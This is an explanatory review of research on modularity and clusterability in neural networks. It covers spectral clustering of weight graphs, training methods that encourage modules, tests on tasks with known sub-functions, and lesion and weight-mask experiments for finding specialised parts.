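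The most informative task had no sensible parts: it used images of random pixels with random labels, which could be learned only by memorizing. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their average n-cut was 9.34, almost the same as the 9.33 of their shuffled copies. Training an unpruned network for 1,000 passes instead of 20 did not help either. So neither repeated weight updates nor pruning alone makes a network more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

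With only 3,000 random images and longer training, networks without dropout memorized every label. Their n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for shuffled copies, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every copy. This gap of 0.41 is larger than the 0.30 gap in the corresponding networks trained on real digits. Clusterability seems to accompany learning, but evidently it does not require a task with natural parts. The groups in a digit classifier need not correspond to loops, strokes or any other feature a person would recognize.

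Groups in the memorizing networks may still have stored different sets of images. Testing that requires examining what each group does, which the clusterability study did not do. The same team took up this question in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, and a later section covers what happened when they switched groups off.

### Making networks easier to divide

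Filan and colleagues also tried to produce clusterable networks. One method penalizes the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian during training. They chose this penalty because, by the Cheeger inequality and its extension to more groups, a low kth eigenvalue guarantees that a good division into k groups exists.

The penalty works by changing individual weights. If the numbers v<sub>i</sub> in an eigenvector are scaled so that the bottom of the ratio R equals 1, the effect of a line's strength on the eigenvalue λ is

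$$\frac{\partial\lambda}{\partial w_{ij}}=(v_i-v_j)^2-\lambda(v_i^2+v_j^2)$$

This is positive for two units with very different numbers, so reducing the eigenvalue means weakening the line between them. It is negative for two units with nearly equal numbers, so the penalty strengthens the line. In the six-unit example, the penalty would weaken the lines between the trios and strengthen those inside them.

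Training could also reduce the penalty without making the network more modular, through the rescaling described earlier, which changes a unit's weights but not what the network computes. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias to a fixed overall size after every update and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. The main experiments measured the trained weights without this rescaling, so their n-cuts depend on the arbitrary scale of each hidden unit's weights.

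They tested the penalty only on a small network, with three hidden layers of 64 units and MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, because calculating the eigenvalues was slow. Just before publication, they discovered that a coding problem had caused most of the delay. After pruning, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but the average for the shuffled copies also fell, from 7.43 to 6.31. About 70% of the improvement therefore came with a change in the mix of large and small weights rather than in their arrangement. Seven of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, compared with four without the penalty.

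The paper says this reduced accuracy only slightly. That is true without pruning, where accuracy was about 96% either way. With pruning, accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so the network made over 50% more mistakes.

The other method took less computation and worked better in fully connected networks. Before training, the researchers randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten labels. They multiplied the weights between units with different labels by 0.6 and between units with the same label by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same, and then trained as usual. After pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled copies and 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% with ordinary starting weights.

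On average, 48% of a group's connection strength in these networks went to units outside the group, compared with 74% in the ordinary networks. Both kinds of network recognized digits equally well, so the task does not determine how separate the groups are. Much of the separation reflects random labels chosen before training.

The method did not work for convolutional networks, which were tested with a milder version that multiplied the weights by 0.8 and 2.8. In the small network, it produced a slight gap that disappeared after pruning. In VGG, the trained n-cut was 8.21 and the shuffled copies averaged below 4, much as without the special starting weights. Later studies trained networks for modularity more directly. One of these, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that choosing the groups by clustering the weights did not help.

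## Networks trained on tasks with known parts

Nobody knows which groups of units a digit classifier should contain, so Filan and colleagues could not check whether their clusters were correct. An experimenter can instead build a task from known sub-functions, train a network on it and compare the detected groups with those sub-functions.

### Grouping units by their connections

Watanabe and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, using their method of grouping the units in a layer by their connections to the layers below and above.

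The method first reduces each weight to a yes or no, counting a connection as present if the weight's absolute value exceeds a threshold. It then describes each group c by a profile. In the profile, τ<sub>c,i</sub> is the probability that an incoming connection to the group comes from unit i in the layer below, and τ′<sub>c,j</sub> is the probability that an outgoing connection leads to unit j in the layer above. With π<sub>c</sub> for the group's share of the layer's units, the probability that unit k belongs to group c is

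$$q_{k,c}\;\propto\;\pi_c\prod_{i\to k}\tau_{c,i}\prod_{k\to j}\tau'_{c,j}$$

where the products run over the units that k connects to.

Suppose a layer has two equally large groups, and 90% of group A's incoming connections come evenly from inputs 1 to 3, with the other 10% spread evenly over inputs 4 to 6. For group B, these percentages are reversed. A hidden unit connected to inputs 1, 2 and 4 scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.003 for A and 0.033 × 0.033 × 0.3 = 0.0003 for B. If we ignore its outgoing connections, the unit belongs to A with probability 0.9.

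Neither the groups nor the profiles are known at the start, so the expectation–maximization algorithm begins with random profiles. It calculates each unit's probability of belonging to each group, uses those probabilities to recalculate the profiles, and repeats these two steps 200 times. The researchers ran it from ten random starts and kept the result that best fit the connections.

A test of the method used three small random networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. One new network, with 45 units in each layer, was trained with an L1 penalty to reproduce the combined data from all three. The method correctly divided the new network into three groups. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar success with two hidden layers, in which each detected group was related only to the inputs and outputs of its own original network.

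Watanabe and colleagues then added bundles of connections between the three original networks to make them depend on one another. The method still recovered the networks almost correctly with up to seven added bundles, but failed with eight or more. Three networks with one hidden layer have six bundles of their own, so with seven added, more than half of all the bundles ran between networks. The method is therefore robust enough to find groups that are heavily connected to one another, so recovering the right groups is no evidence that a person could study them one at a time.

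### Pruning units, then connections

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) set a harder test in *Neural Sculpting*, in which the parts formed a hierarchy. They used Boolean functions, which turn on-off inputs into on-off outputs through steps such as AND and OR. Some of their sub-functions were input-separable, meaning they drew on different inputs. Others were reused, meaning several later steps depended on their results.

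After ordinary training, a network's weights did not always reflect the separate parts of its task. In one task, outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. For each input and output, the researchers multiplied the absolute weights along every path between them and added up the products. This sum should have been smaller for unrelated inputs and outputs. It was significantly smaller in the three networks with one hidden layer, but not in the six with two or three, although all nine computed the function perfectly.

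One likely reason is that paths with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose input 3 feeds two identical hidden units, which send weights of 1 and −1 to output 1. Input 3 then has no effect on output 1, but the absolute strengths of the two paths add up to 2. A weight graph that ignores signs also misses this cancellation. The statistical test could also easily have missed a real difference, since it compared only four path totals with four others in each network.

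Another task had a reused sub-function. A network with hidden layers of just three and two units could learn the task, but wider networks spread 90% of their path strength over nearly all their hidden units.

The researchers addressed this by removing everything the task did not need. They started with hidden units and scored each by |a × ∂L/∂a|, where a is the unit's activity and L is the network's error. This score estimates how much the error would change if the unit's activity were set to zero. They removed the units with the lowest scores, retrained the network and repeated the process until accuracy dropped. Then they returned to the last good network and halved the number of units removed per round, continuing until they could not remove even one without losing accuracy. They then pruned individual connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights.

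The order of pruning affects the result. Pruning only connections usually revealed the two reused units in the second hidden layer but not the three in the first. The researchers suggest that early pruning removed some connections from every unit, leaving none with enough to compute a densely connected sub-function.

To find modules in the pruned network, they listed the later units that each unit could reach by any path, and clustered units in the same layer whose lists were similar. They chose the number of clusters with a version of Newman's Q, but this could not detect when a layer was all one cluster or when every unit was its own cluster, so they added a separability test for those cases. If two units reach o<sub>1</sub> and o<sub>2</sub> of the g later units, they would share an average of o<sub>1</sub>o<sub>2</sub>/g of them by chance. For example, if there are 20 later units, and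 one unit reaches 8 of them and the other reaches 10, the expected overlap is 4. An overlap of 2 would count as evidence that the two units belong in different clusters.

Finally, they merged two clusters in neighbouring layers if the connections between them made up a large enough share of both the connections leaving the lower cluster and those entering the upper one. The threshold was 90% for Boolean tasks and 60% for tasks with images.

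Each Boolean function was tested with three widths, three depths and four random starts, for 36 trials per function. The method usually found the known structure if the network had enough layers. Networks with too few layers for the hierarchy merged its later stages into one module. The method also succeeded less often when two sub-functions shared more of their inputs, or when fewer outputs used a sub-function.

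In a task with two handwritten digits side by side and ten separate outputs for each, 33 of 36 networks divided into two completely separate modules. The split was much cleaner than Filan and colleagues found with their side-by-side images, but their tasks required a single answer for both images, whereas these networks could simply become two classifiers.

A final task did require the network to combine the digits. The network had to recognize two digits from 0 to 7 and calculate three Boolean functions of their bits. The method usually found the three output modules, and in deeper networks it also found a module for each image. It rarely divided the middle layers correctly, often putting all their units in one cluster. This is a serious limitation because an observer can often guess the parts nearest the inputs and outputs from the task, and needs the most help with the middle.

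### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) produced modules during training by adding noise to the units' activity, whereas pruning reveals modules by removing connections after training. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input, so a perfectly modular network would contain four separate channels. The layers were fully connected, so the channels were all mixed together at the start.

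The noise added to a unit with activity h had a standard deviation of 0.1 × |h|<sup>α/2</sup>. The researchers compared three values of α.

| α | type of noise | standard deviation at activity 1 | at activity 4 | wiring after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | additive | 0.1 | 0.1 | mixed |
| 1 | Poisson | 0.1 | 0.2 | four groups |
| 2 | multiplicative | 0.1 | 0.4 | four groups, the clearest |

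To count the groups, they compared the absolute values of the incoming weights for each pair of units in a layer. The similarity is 1 if these values are proportional and 0 if the units share no inputs. They used these similarities to calculate the normalized Laplacian, the matrix that Filan and colleagues used for spectral clustering. Each completely separate group contributes an eigenvalue of 0, so four clear groups give four eigenvalues near 0 and a large gap before the fifth. This pattern appeared with Poisson and multiplicative noise.

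The explanation lies in how much error the noise adds. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected addition to the squared error is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_k |h_k|^{\alpha}\sum_j W_{jk}^2$$

where σ is the noise strength, h<sub>k</sub> is the activity of hidden unit k and W<sub>jk</sub> is its weight to output j.

A linear network with two hidden units can copy two inputs to two outputs by giving each input its own hidden unit, or by mixing the inputs equally and separating them again at the output. If only one input is active at a time, with a value of 1, the hidden units have activities of 1 and 0 in the separate design and 0.71 each in the mixed one. In both designs, each hidden unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1. Additive noise therefore adds the same error, 2σ², to both. Poisson noise, whose variance is proportional to activity, adds σ² to the separate design and 1.41σ²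 to the mixed one, so training with Poisson noise favours the separate design.

With multiplicative noise, the two designs tie again at σ². This agrees with the experiments, in which a linear network trained with this noise stayed mixed. The benefit of the noise depends on units responding nonlinearly. Units whose activity levels off, such as tanh units, also gave less modular wiring than units whose activity could keep rising.

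Noise slows learning and, if too strong, increases the error. Qian and colleagues therefore also trained networks without noise, instead penalizing the sum of W²h² over all the weights, where h is the activity of the sending unit. This penalty produced modules too, while an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights did not. Dropout also produced modules. It acts like multiplicative noise because silencing a unit causes a bigger disturbance the more active the unit is. This could help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' pruned digit classifiers more clusterable.

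The penalty also correctly located the step at which each of two tasks mixed its channels. When the task combined two of the four inputs before applying the nonlinear functions, the first layer had three groups and the later layers had four. When the mixing came after the functions, the earlier layers had four groups and the last layer did the mixing.

Finding modules this way takes a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. The number of examples needed grows roughly as D × m<sup>D</sup>, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of intervals each input's range must be divided into. If m were 5, four inputs would require about 2,500 examples and eight would require about 3 million. In the experiments, the number of examples needed also grew exponentially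 with the number of inputs.

With enough training examples, networks trained with the penalty made smaller errors than L2-trained networks when the researchers added noise during testing. This advantage appeared as the four groups emerged. The researchers attribute it to modularity, because a mixed network relies on unwanted influences cancelling out, and noise upsets the cancellation. But the penalty was derived from the error caused by this kind of noise, so it might have made the networks robust even without modules.

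The researchers tested generalisation using networks they had wired as modular from the start. One task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. The modular network also gave accurate answers when the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. Each of the modular network's two modules had learned to square its input, as the function requires.

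Even so, in two or three of every 20 modular networks, the modules learned to output the square of a positive input but a negative value for a negative input. This fits every training example, because the last part of the network can discard the sign when both inputs share it, but it fails when the signs differ. The modules in these networks were exactly as separate as those in the successful ones, so the wiring was enough to identify which inputs each module used but not what it computed.

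### Clear groups in activity, faint groups in weights

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, divided the units of each recurrent network into two equal groups before training. To make the groups behave independently, they trained the network to minimize the mutual information between them, along with the task error and an L2 penalty. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one group's activity from the other's. A second network estimated the mutual information by learning to distinguish real pairs of activity patterns from shuffled ones.

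The first task was to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses could switch each bit on or off. All 20 networks trained with the mutual-information term succeeded, as did 20 trained without it. In the example shown of a network trained without the term, most units responded to both bits. A task with two independent parts therefore does not force a network to use separate groups of units.

For the networks trained with the term, the researchers measured Newman's Q for the preset groups. Q averaged 0.299 when calculated from correlations between the units' activity, but 0.114 ± 0.049 when calculated from the recurrent weights. The weight-based Q was below 0.1 in 10 of the 20 networks. For two groups with equal total strength, a Q of 0.114 means that 61% of the connection strength lies within the groups, compared with 50% under Newman's null model.

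Tomoda and colleagues describe the ten networks with low weight modularity (Q) as functionally specialised, but the one they examine in detail is not, so its low Q was accurate. One of its groups handled both bits, while the other had lost most of its connections and was filled with random noise. The noise met the independence requirement even though that group did no part of the task.

The second task better illustrates how weights can mislead. Networks received the sum of two chaotic signals and accurately separated them. The researchers searched for communities in the activity correlations without using the preset groups, then measured how well the two agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged 0.926 ± 0.224, a spread that one complete failure among 20 otherwise near-perfect matches would produce. Without the mutual-information term, it was 0.018. With the term, Q for the weights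 was only 0.088 ± 0.035, so about 41% of the connection strength still crossed between the groups.

Removing the L2 penalty widened the gap further.

| signal-separation networks | Q from activity | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| with L2 penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| without L2 penalty | 0.380 | 0.013 |

The groups were equally distinct in their activity, but their separation in the weights almost disappeared. This is plausibly because unneeded connections between the groups can remain if their effects cancel or hardly matter, and only the penalty shrinks them. Weight modularity therefore depended heavily on how training treated unneeded weights. A researcher with only the second set's weights would probably have concluded that those networks contained no groups.

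Part of the gap may come from the measurement. The gated units in these networks have three recurrent weight matrices, but the researchers calculated Q from only one, leaving out the two that control when a unit updates or ignores its past. They also did not search the weights for communities, so the study does not show how well such a search would have matched the preset groups.

The close match in activity also does not show that each group handled a separate part of the task. Training had directly rewarded independence between these same groups, so the match mainly confirms that training worked. Comparing weights failed to detect a real division in activity, but in some networks that division did not line up with the two signals and so did not correspond to the parts of the task.

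### Applying these methods to unknown tasks

Success on a built task shows that a method can find known parts under suitable conditions, but with an unknown task, a researcher cannot tell whether the conditions are suitable. Patil and colleagues chose their settings by how often those settings recovered the known structure. Of the four criteria they tried for choosing the number of clusters, two succeeded 99% of the time and the other two 49%. For the reused sub-function in networks with two hidden layers, changing the learning rate and the number of examples per update also raised the success rate from none of four networks to all four, even though every network computed the function perfectly.

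There may also be more than one valid way to divide a task into parts. "A and (B or C)" gives the same output as "(A and B) or (A and C)", but only the first contains the sub-function "B or C". Many of the trials that Patil and colleagues counted as failures produced a valid alternative of this kind, typically with two to six more connections than the intended one. The groups found in a network may therefore show how that network solves a task but not how the task is built, and another network might solve it differently.

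Artificial tasks often have unrelated inputs, but real tasks rarely do. Watanabe and colleagues trained 300 networks on data from three independent sources and found that, under most settings, networks with higher modularity made smaller errors on new data. In one setting, the correlation between modularity and error was −0.58. As they made the inputs more dependent on one another, the relationship weakened and then disappeared. They also found almost no correlation (−0.028) in 300 networks trained on statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities, such as births, households and migration. Most of these figures presumably rise with population, so the inputs would be far from independent.

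The parts of a real task might not correspond to groups of units. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two numbers. They silenced each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected, then kept only the weights most important for one calculation. When a network had been trained with an L1 penalty, this reduced version could still largely do that calculation but did worse on the others. Weights selective for one calculation were concentrated in the deeper layers, while many weights in the early layers served several. One unit can have weights that belong to different calculations, so a method that assigns each unit to only one group could not represent these sets of weights.

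Tasks with known parts mainly test whether a method misses real structure, so tasks without parts are needed to test for false detections. Patil and colleagues included one, a densely connected Boolean function, and usually found a single module, which is the correct result. Filan and colleagues' memorization experiment was less reassuring, because the networks divided better than their shuffled copies even though the task had no natural parts.

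## Switching off groups of units to see what they do

Hod and colleagues switched off clusters of units in image classifiers one at a time to test whether the clusters perform different sub-tasks. Filan later wrote that if they do not, the relevance of finding them "is unclear".

### Importance and coherence

The study's two proxies for local specialisation are based on an ideal modular network, in which each group of units performs a single sub-task that no other group performs, and the overall task requires all of these sub-tasks. Removing any group would then harm performance (*importance*), and the units in a group would tend to respond to related input features (*coherence*). Neither property guarantees that a person could recognise the sub-task.

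The researchers divided each weight graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks, using the spectral method described earlier. Because layers at different depths respond to different kinds of features, the researchers split each cluster by layer and treated the units in each layer as a separate group. They compared every group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

Importance is the drop in accuracy on new images after setting all the weights into and out of the group to zero. There are three measures of coherence. The class range is the accuracy drop for the worst-affected class minus the drop for the least-affected class, so a group that mattered only for pictures of cats would have a large range. The other two measures use an image created by gradient ascent to excite the whole group as much as possible. The visualisation score is the size of the group's total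 response to this image, which is high if a single image can strongly excite all the units at once. The output entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across the classes when shown the image, and a low value suggests that the group is tied to one class.

To combine the results for a network, they ranked each group among the 20 (itself and its 19 random counterparts). A group with rank r, counting from the most important, has the percentile p = (r − 0.5)/20. For n groups, the Fisher statistic is

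$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If clusters were no different from random groups, F would average 0.98, and 2nF would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, from which the researchers computed a p-value. They trained five networks of each smaller design and averaged the five p-values, so that one unusual network could not produce a significant result alone. If there were no real effect, the average would be 0.1 or less only about three times in 10,000. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This set the cut-off at p = 0.025.

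The logarithm gives the top ranks far more influence than the bottom ones. A group contributes 3.69 to the sum if it ranks first and 0.03 if it ranks last. If half the groups ranked first and half ranked last, F would be 1.86, although the average rank would be no better than chance. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for a cluster and μ is the mean for its random counterparts. This measure is 1 when x equals μ and 1.2 when x is 50% above μ.

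### Which clusters beat random groups

The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. The researchers did not lesion VGG-19 or calculate visualisation scores for ResNet-18.

| network | importance: F | importance: effect | visualisation score: F | visualisation score: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.00 |
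| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |

In all five lesioned networks, the groups that did the most damage when removed included more clusters than expected. But the average cluster was more important than a random group in only two networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, an effect of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage done by removing a random group.

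The researchers count a high F with a low effect as a success, because the clustering has found some important groups. But F could also be high simply because the clustering sorted units by how much the network relied on them. If the algorithm puts barely used channels together, their groups will rank near the bottom, while groups of heavily used channels rank near the top. This is plausible for the CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with an L2 penalty, since that penalty produced tiny, almost disconnected clusters in some of Filan and colleagues' networks.

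The team also tried clustering each layer separately, and clustering units by correlations in their activity instead of by weights. Across the four methods and five networks, importance was significant in 19 of 20 cases, but the average effect was clearly above 1 in only five. Correlation-based clusters were not reliably more important than weight-based ones, even though they were based on information about how the network behaves.

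The evidence on coherence is mixed. Visualisation scores were significant in 15 of 20 cases, though the differences for weight-based clusters were small, around 10% for the ImageNet networks in the table. The class range was significant in only two cases, and its average effect was below 1 in all 20. In VGG-16, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was more even across classes. Output entropy was significant in four cases. So the clusters do not correspond to classes, and the units in a cluster share some feature of the image.

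In one simple case, that feature may be position in the image. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks to add two digits placed side by side, then drew a picture of the pixels that each first-layer cluster responded to. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so much less. For weight-based clusters, this result partly follows from the method, because the weight graph includes the pixels and the algorithm groups units with the pixels they connect to most strongly.

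*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper from the same team, describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The lesion results support the weaker claim that clustering can help a researcher decide which groups to examine first.

### Learning which weights a task needs

A cluster of units may be the wrong thing to remove. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that units can act as mere wires, and that two computations may pass through the same unit while using different weights. They therefore looked for modules among individual weights rather than groups of units.

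Their method starts with a task and searches for the part of the network that performs it. They first train a network normally and freeze its weights. They then give each weight a number l<sub>i</sub>, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

$$P(\text{keep weight } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Every probability starts at 0.9. At each step, the computer randomly keeps or deletes each weight according to its probability, runs the thinned network on the chosen task, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

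$$\text{task error}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every probability down, so the mask keeps only the weights required for the task. A keep-or-delete choice has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method uses a smooth approximation when it calculates the adjustments. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability exceeds 0.5. The researchers avoided masks with intermediate values because these could rescale the weights, changing what the network computes.

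The result depends on α. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task does not need, and different tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too large, the mask deletes essential weights. The researchers set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then reducing it slightly.

If tasks A and B use different weights, a mask trained on A should work on A and fail on B. But failure on B is only weak evidence that the weights are different. One of the networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that selected the operation. With the addition mask, the feedforward version tended to add even when the input selected multiplication. The mask may have removed just the weights that switch between the operations, since a network doesn't need them if every example is addition.

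The inverted-mask test is more informative. It deletes exactly the weights that the mask for A kept. If those weights serve only A, the remaining network should fail on A and still perform B.

### The same sum, learned twice

Csordás and colleagues used this test to check whether networks reuse weights when they must do the same thing twice. They trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what it remembers, to calculate a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each sum had separate input and output units. They gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both sums. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 1%.

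| weights kept | feedforward: a + b | feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| all except mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| all except mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a double dissociation, and in the LSTM it is almost perfect, yet the two sets of weights perform the same operation. So a double dissociation can show that two parts work separately without showing that they do different kinds of work.

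Addition and multiplication, which used the same input and output units, were harder to separate. Deleting the addition weights from the feedforward network left it with 13% accuracy on addition and 69% on multiplication. Deleting the multiplication weights, which were 3.8 times as numerous, left it with 20% or less on both. In the LSTM, either deletion reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks specialise to some extent but do not reuse weights for repeated operations, and that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on the operation being performed.

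To check whether the method could have missed shared weights, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other in a trained feedforward network, which forced both sums through the same hidden weights. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers, as expected.

In a more demanding experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels rearranged in a different way. They reset the first layer for each task so that it could learn to undo the rearrangement, which would have let the later layers do the same job every time. But while the network had spare capacity, successive tasks shared less than 20% of their weights. The researchers suggest that reuse is difficult because a network must convert data from different places into the same form before one module can process it, and its weights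 have no special structure for doing so.

The masks also revealed class-specific parts in convolutional networks, where Hod and colleagues' clusters had shown almost none. Training a mask on CIFAR-10 with one class left out lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 percentage points in a small network and by almost 100 in a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds.

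These drops may exaggerate how much each class depends on weights of its own. When a class is missing from the examples, any tendency to predict it counts as an error, so mask training favors deleting weights that support the class, even if other classes use them a little. Still, the contrast with the clusters makes sense, because weights that serve one class can be scattered over units that serve many, and lesioning whole units would not isolate them.

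### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

Both studies leave open what it means for two units to have the same function. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared two answers in *Clustering units in neural networks*. Units might be similar because the same inputs drive them (upstream similarity) or because they have the same effects on the output (downstream similarity).

One pair of measures uses sensitivity to small changes. With h<sub>i</sub> for the activity of unit i, x<sub>a</sub> for the inputs and y<sub>b</sub> for the outputs, and with angle brackets for an average over test images, the measures are

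$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij}=\left|\left\langle\sum_a\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_a}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_a}\right\rangle\right|,\qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij}=\left|\left\langle\sum_b\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial h_j}\right\rangle\right|$$

The first measure is large if changing the same pixels changes both units. The second is large if changing either unit changes the same outputs. The researchers added another upstream measure, the covariance of the two units' activity across images. They also added another downstream measure, the second derivative of the network's error with respect to both units, which shows how far the effect of changing one depends on the other. Each of the four measures also had a version that corrected for how strongly individual units respond, making eight in total.

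For each measure of similarity between units, Lange and colleagues searched every hidden layer for the groups with the highest Newman's Q, using the similarities in place of weights. The networks were fully connected and trained on MNIST. In the main experiment, they had two hidden layers of 64 units, and Lange and colleagues kept 249 of the 270 networks after discarding those with less than 80% accuracy.

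Different upstream measures usually produced similar groups of units, and so did different downstream measures. But the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups in the same layer of the same network. The result was the same in wider and deeper networks.

Different groupings can have almost the same Q, so the disagreement between measures might have meant little. To check, the researchers took the best groups under one measure and calculated their Q under another. Groups again transferred much better between two upstream measures, or between two downstream measures, than from one kind to the other. Training slightly increased agreement between the two kinds. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part cannot reflect anything the networks learned.

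A network with four hidden units shows how both groupings can be right. Input 1 drives units 1 and 2, and input 2 drives units 3 and 4. Units 1 and 3 feed output A, units 2 and 4 feed output B, and all eight weights are equal. The upstream groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the downstream groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each grouping has a Q of 0.5 under its own similarity measure, the maximum for two equal groups, and −0.5 under the other.

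The weights alone don't show which grouping is better. With inputs and outputs included, the weight graph is a ring of eight points. Splitting it in half so that each half contains one group gives an n-cut of 0.5 for either grouping, so a clustering algorithm would have to choose between them arbitrarily.

### Three definitions of a module

The three research teams would look for different things in this four-unit network. Hod and colleagues would test whichever groups the clustering returned. Removing units 1 and 3 would destroy output A and spare output B, so these units would look specialised. Removing units 1 and 2 would damage both outputs, which would look like general harm even though they carry all the network's information about input 1. But units 1 and 2 would do better on Hod and colleagues' visualisation score, because one input excites both. This may be why their clusters looked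 coherent when judged by images but not when judged by classes.

Csordás and colleagues' method would require choosing a task first. For output A, the mask would keep the four weights on the paths through units 1 and 3. For a task in which only input 1 varied, it would keep the four weights on the paths through units 1 and 2. The resulting modules can overlap. Each task gives one module, so the method can find only functions that someone thought to test.

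Lange and colleagues would report both groupings. Finding them requires neither a lesion nor a list of sub-tasks, but a group of similar units is not necessarily a module in the ordinary sense. Dropout raised Q more than any other method they tried, apparently by turning units into near-copies of one another, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They suggest that this copying could also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. If so, some of those clusters may consist of redundant units.

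### When a lesion misleads

Any network performs worse if enough of it is missing, so damage alone does not show that a group is special. Hod and colleagues' random groups control for the number of units and the layer, but not for how strong or active the units are. Removing a cluster of unusually strong units could do more damage than removing a random group, even if the cluster has no function of its own. Random groups with similar total weight and average activity would be a better comparison. Measuring a second task also helps. In the double-addition networks, deleting the weights for one sum left the other at least 92% correct, which rules out general damage.

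Zeroing a unit can also hurt the network's performance for reasons unrelated to the information the unit carries. Suppose a unit's activity always stays between 4 and 6, and the next layer has adapted to an average of 5. Setting the activity to zero shifts the next layer's input five times as far from its average as the unit ever does. The network may fail because it has never received such an input. Comparing the cluster with random groups partly controls for this, since the researchers zero those too, but not if the cluster's units are more active. A gentler lesion replaces each unit's activity with its average, or with its activity for another image chosen at random, which removes the information and keeps the input close to its usual range. Lange and colleagues' downstream measures avoid the problem because they are based on tiny changes, but they cannot show what would happen if a unit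 were missing.

Deleting the right weights can make even an untrained random network perform some tasks, so a mask might create a new solution instead of revealing the one the network uses. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by applying a trained mask to only about half of the network's weights, in either the early or the late layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except the large feedforward network for double addition with its early layers masked, and a smaller version of that network passed the test.

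Redundancy is the hardest problem to rule out. If either of two groups can do a job, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher may conclude that neither does it. Csordás and colleagues found signs of this in the double-addition networks. They deleted the hidden weights that had seemed necessary for one sum, but left every input and output weight in place. The network still got about 90% of the answers right for that sum. The weights selected by the mask were sufficient for the sum, but other routes through the hidden layers could replace them. They found less redundancy in small convolutional networks, where two masks trained separately for the same pair of classes overlapped by 93%. That much overlap would be unlikely if many different sets of weights could do the job equally well.

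Redundancy can also make a cluster look more important than it is. If a cluster consists of near-copies, removing it deletes every copy, whereas removing a random group of the same size usually leaves some. Removing the cluster would then do more damage even if it only detected one simple feature. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think redundancy does not explain all their results. Correlation-based clustering should be better at finding copies, but its clusters were not reliably more important. They also report that the CIFAR-10 networks they trained without dropout or an L2 penalty often scored higher, even though these networks should contain fewer copies.

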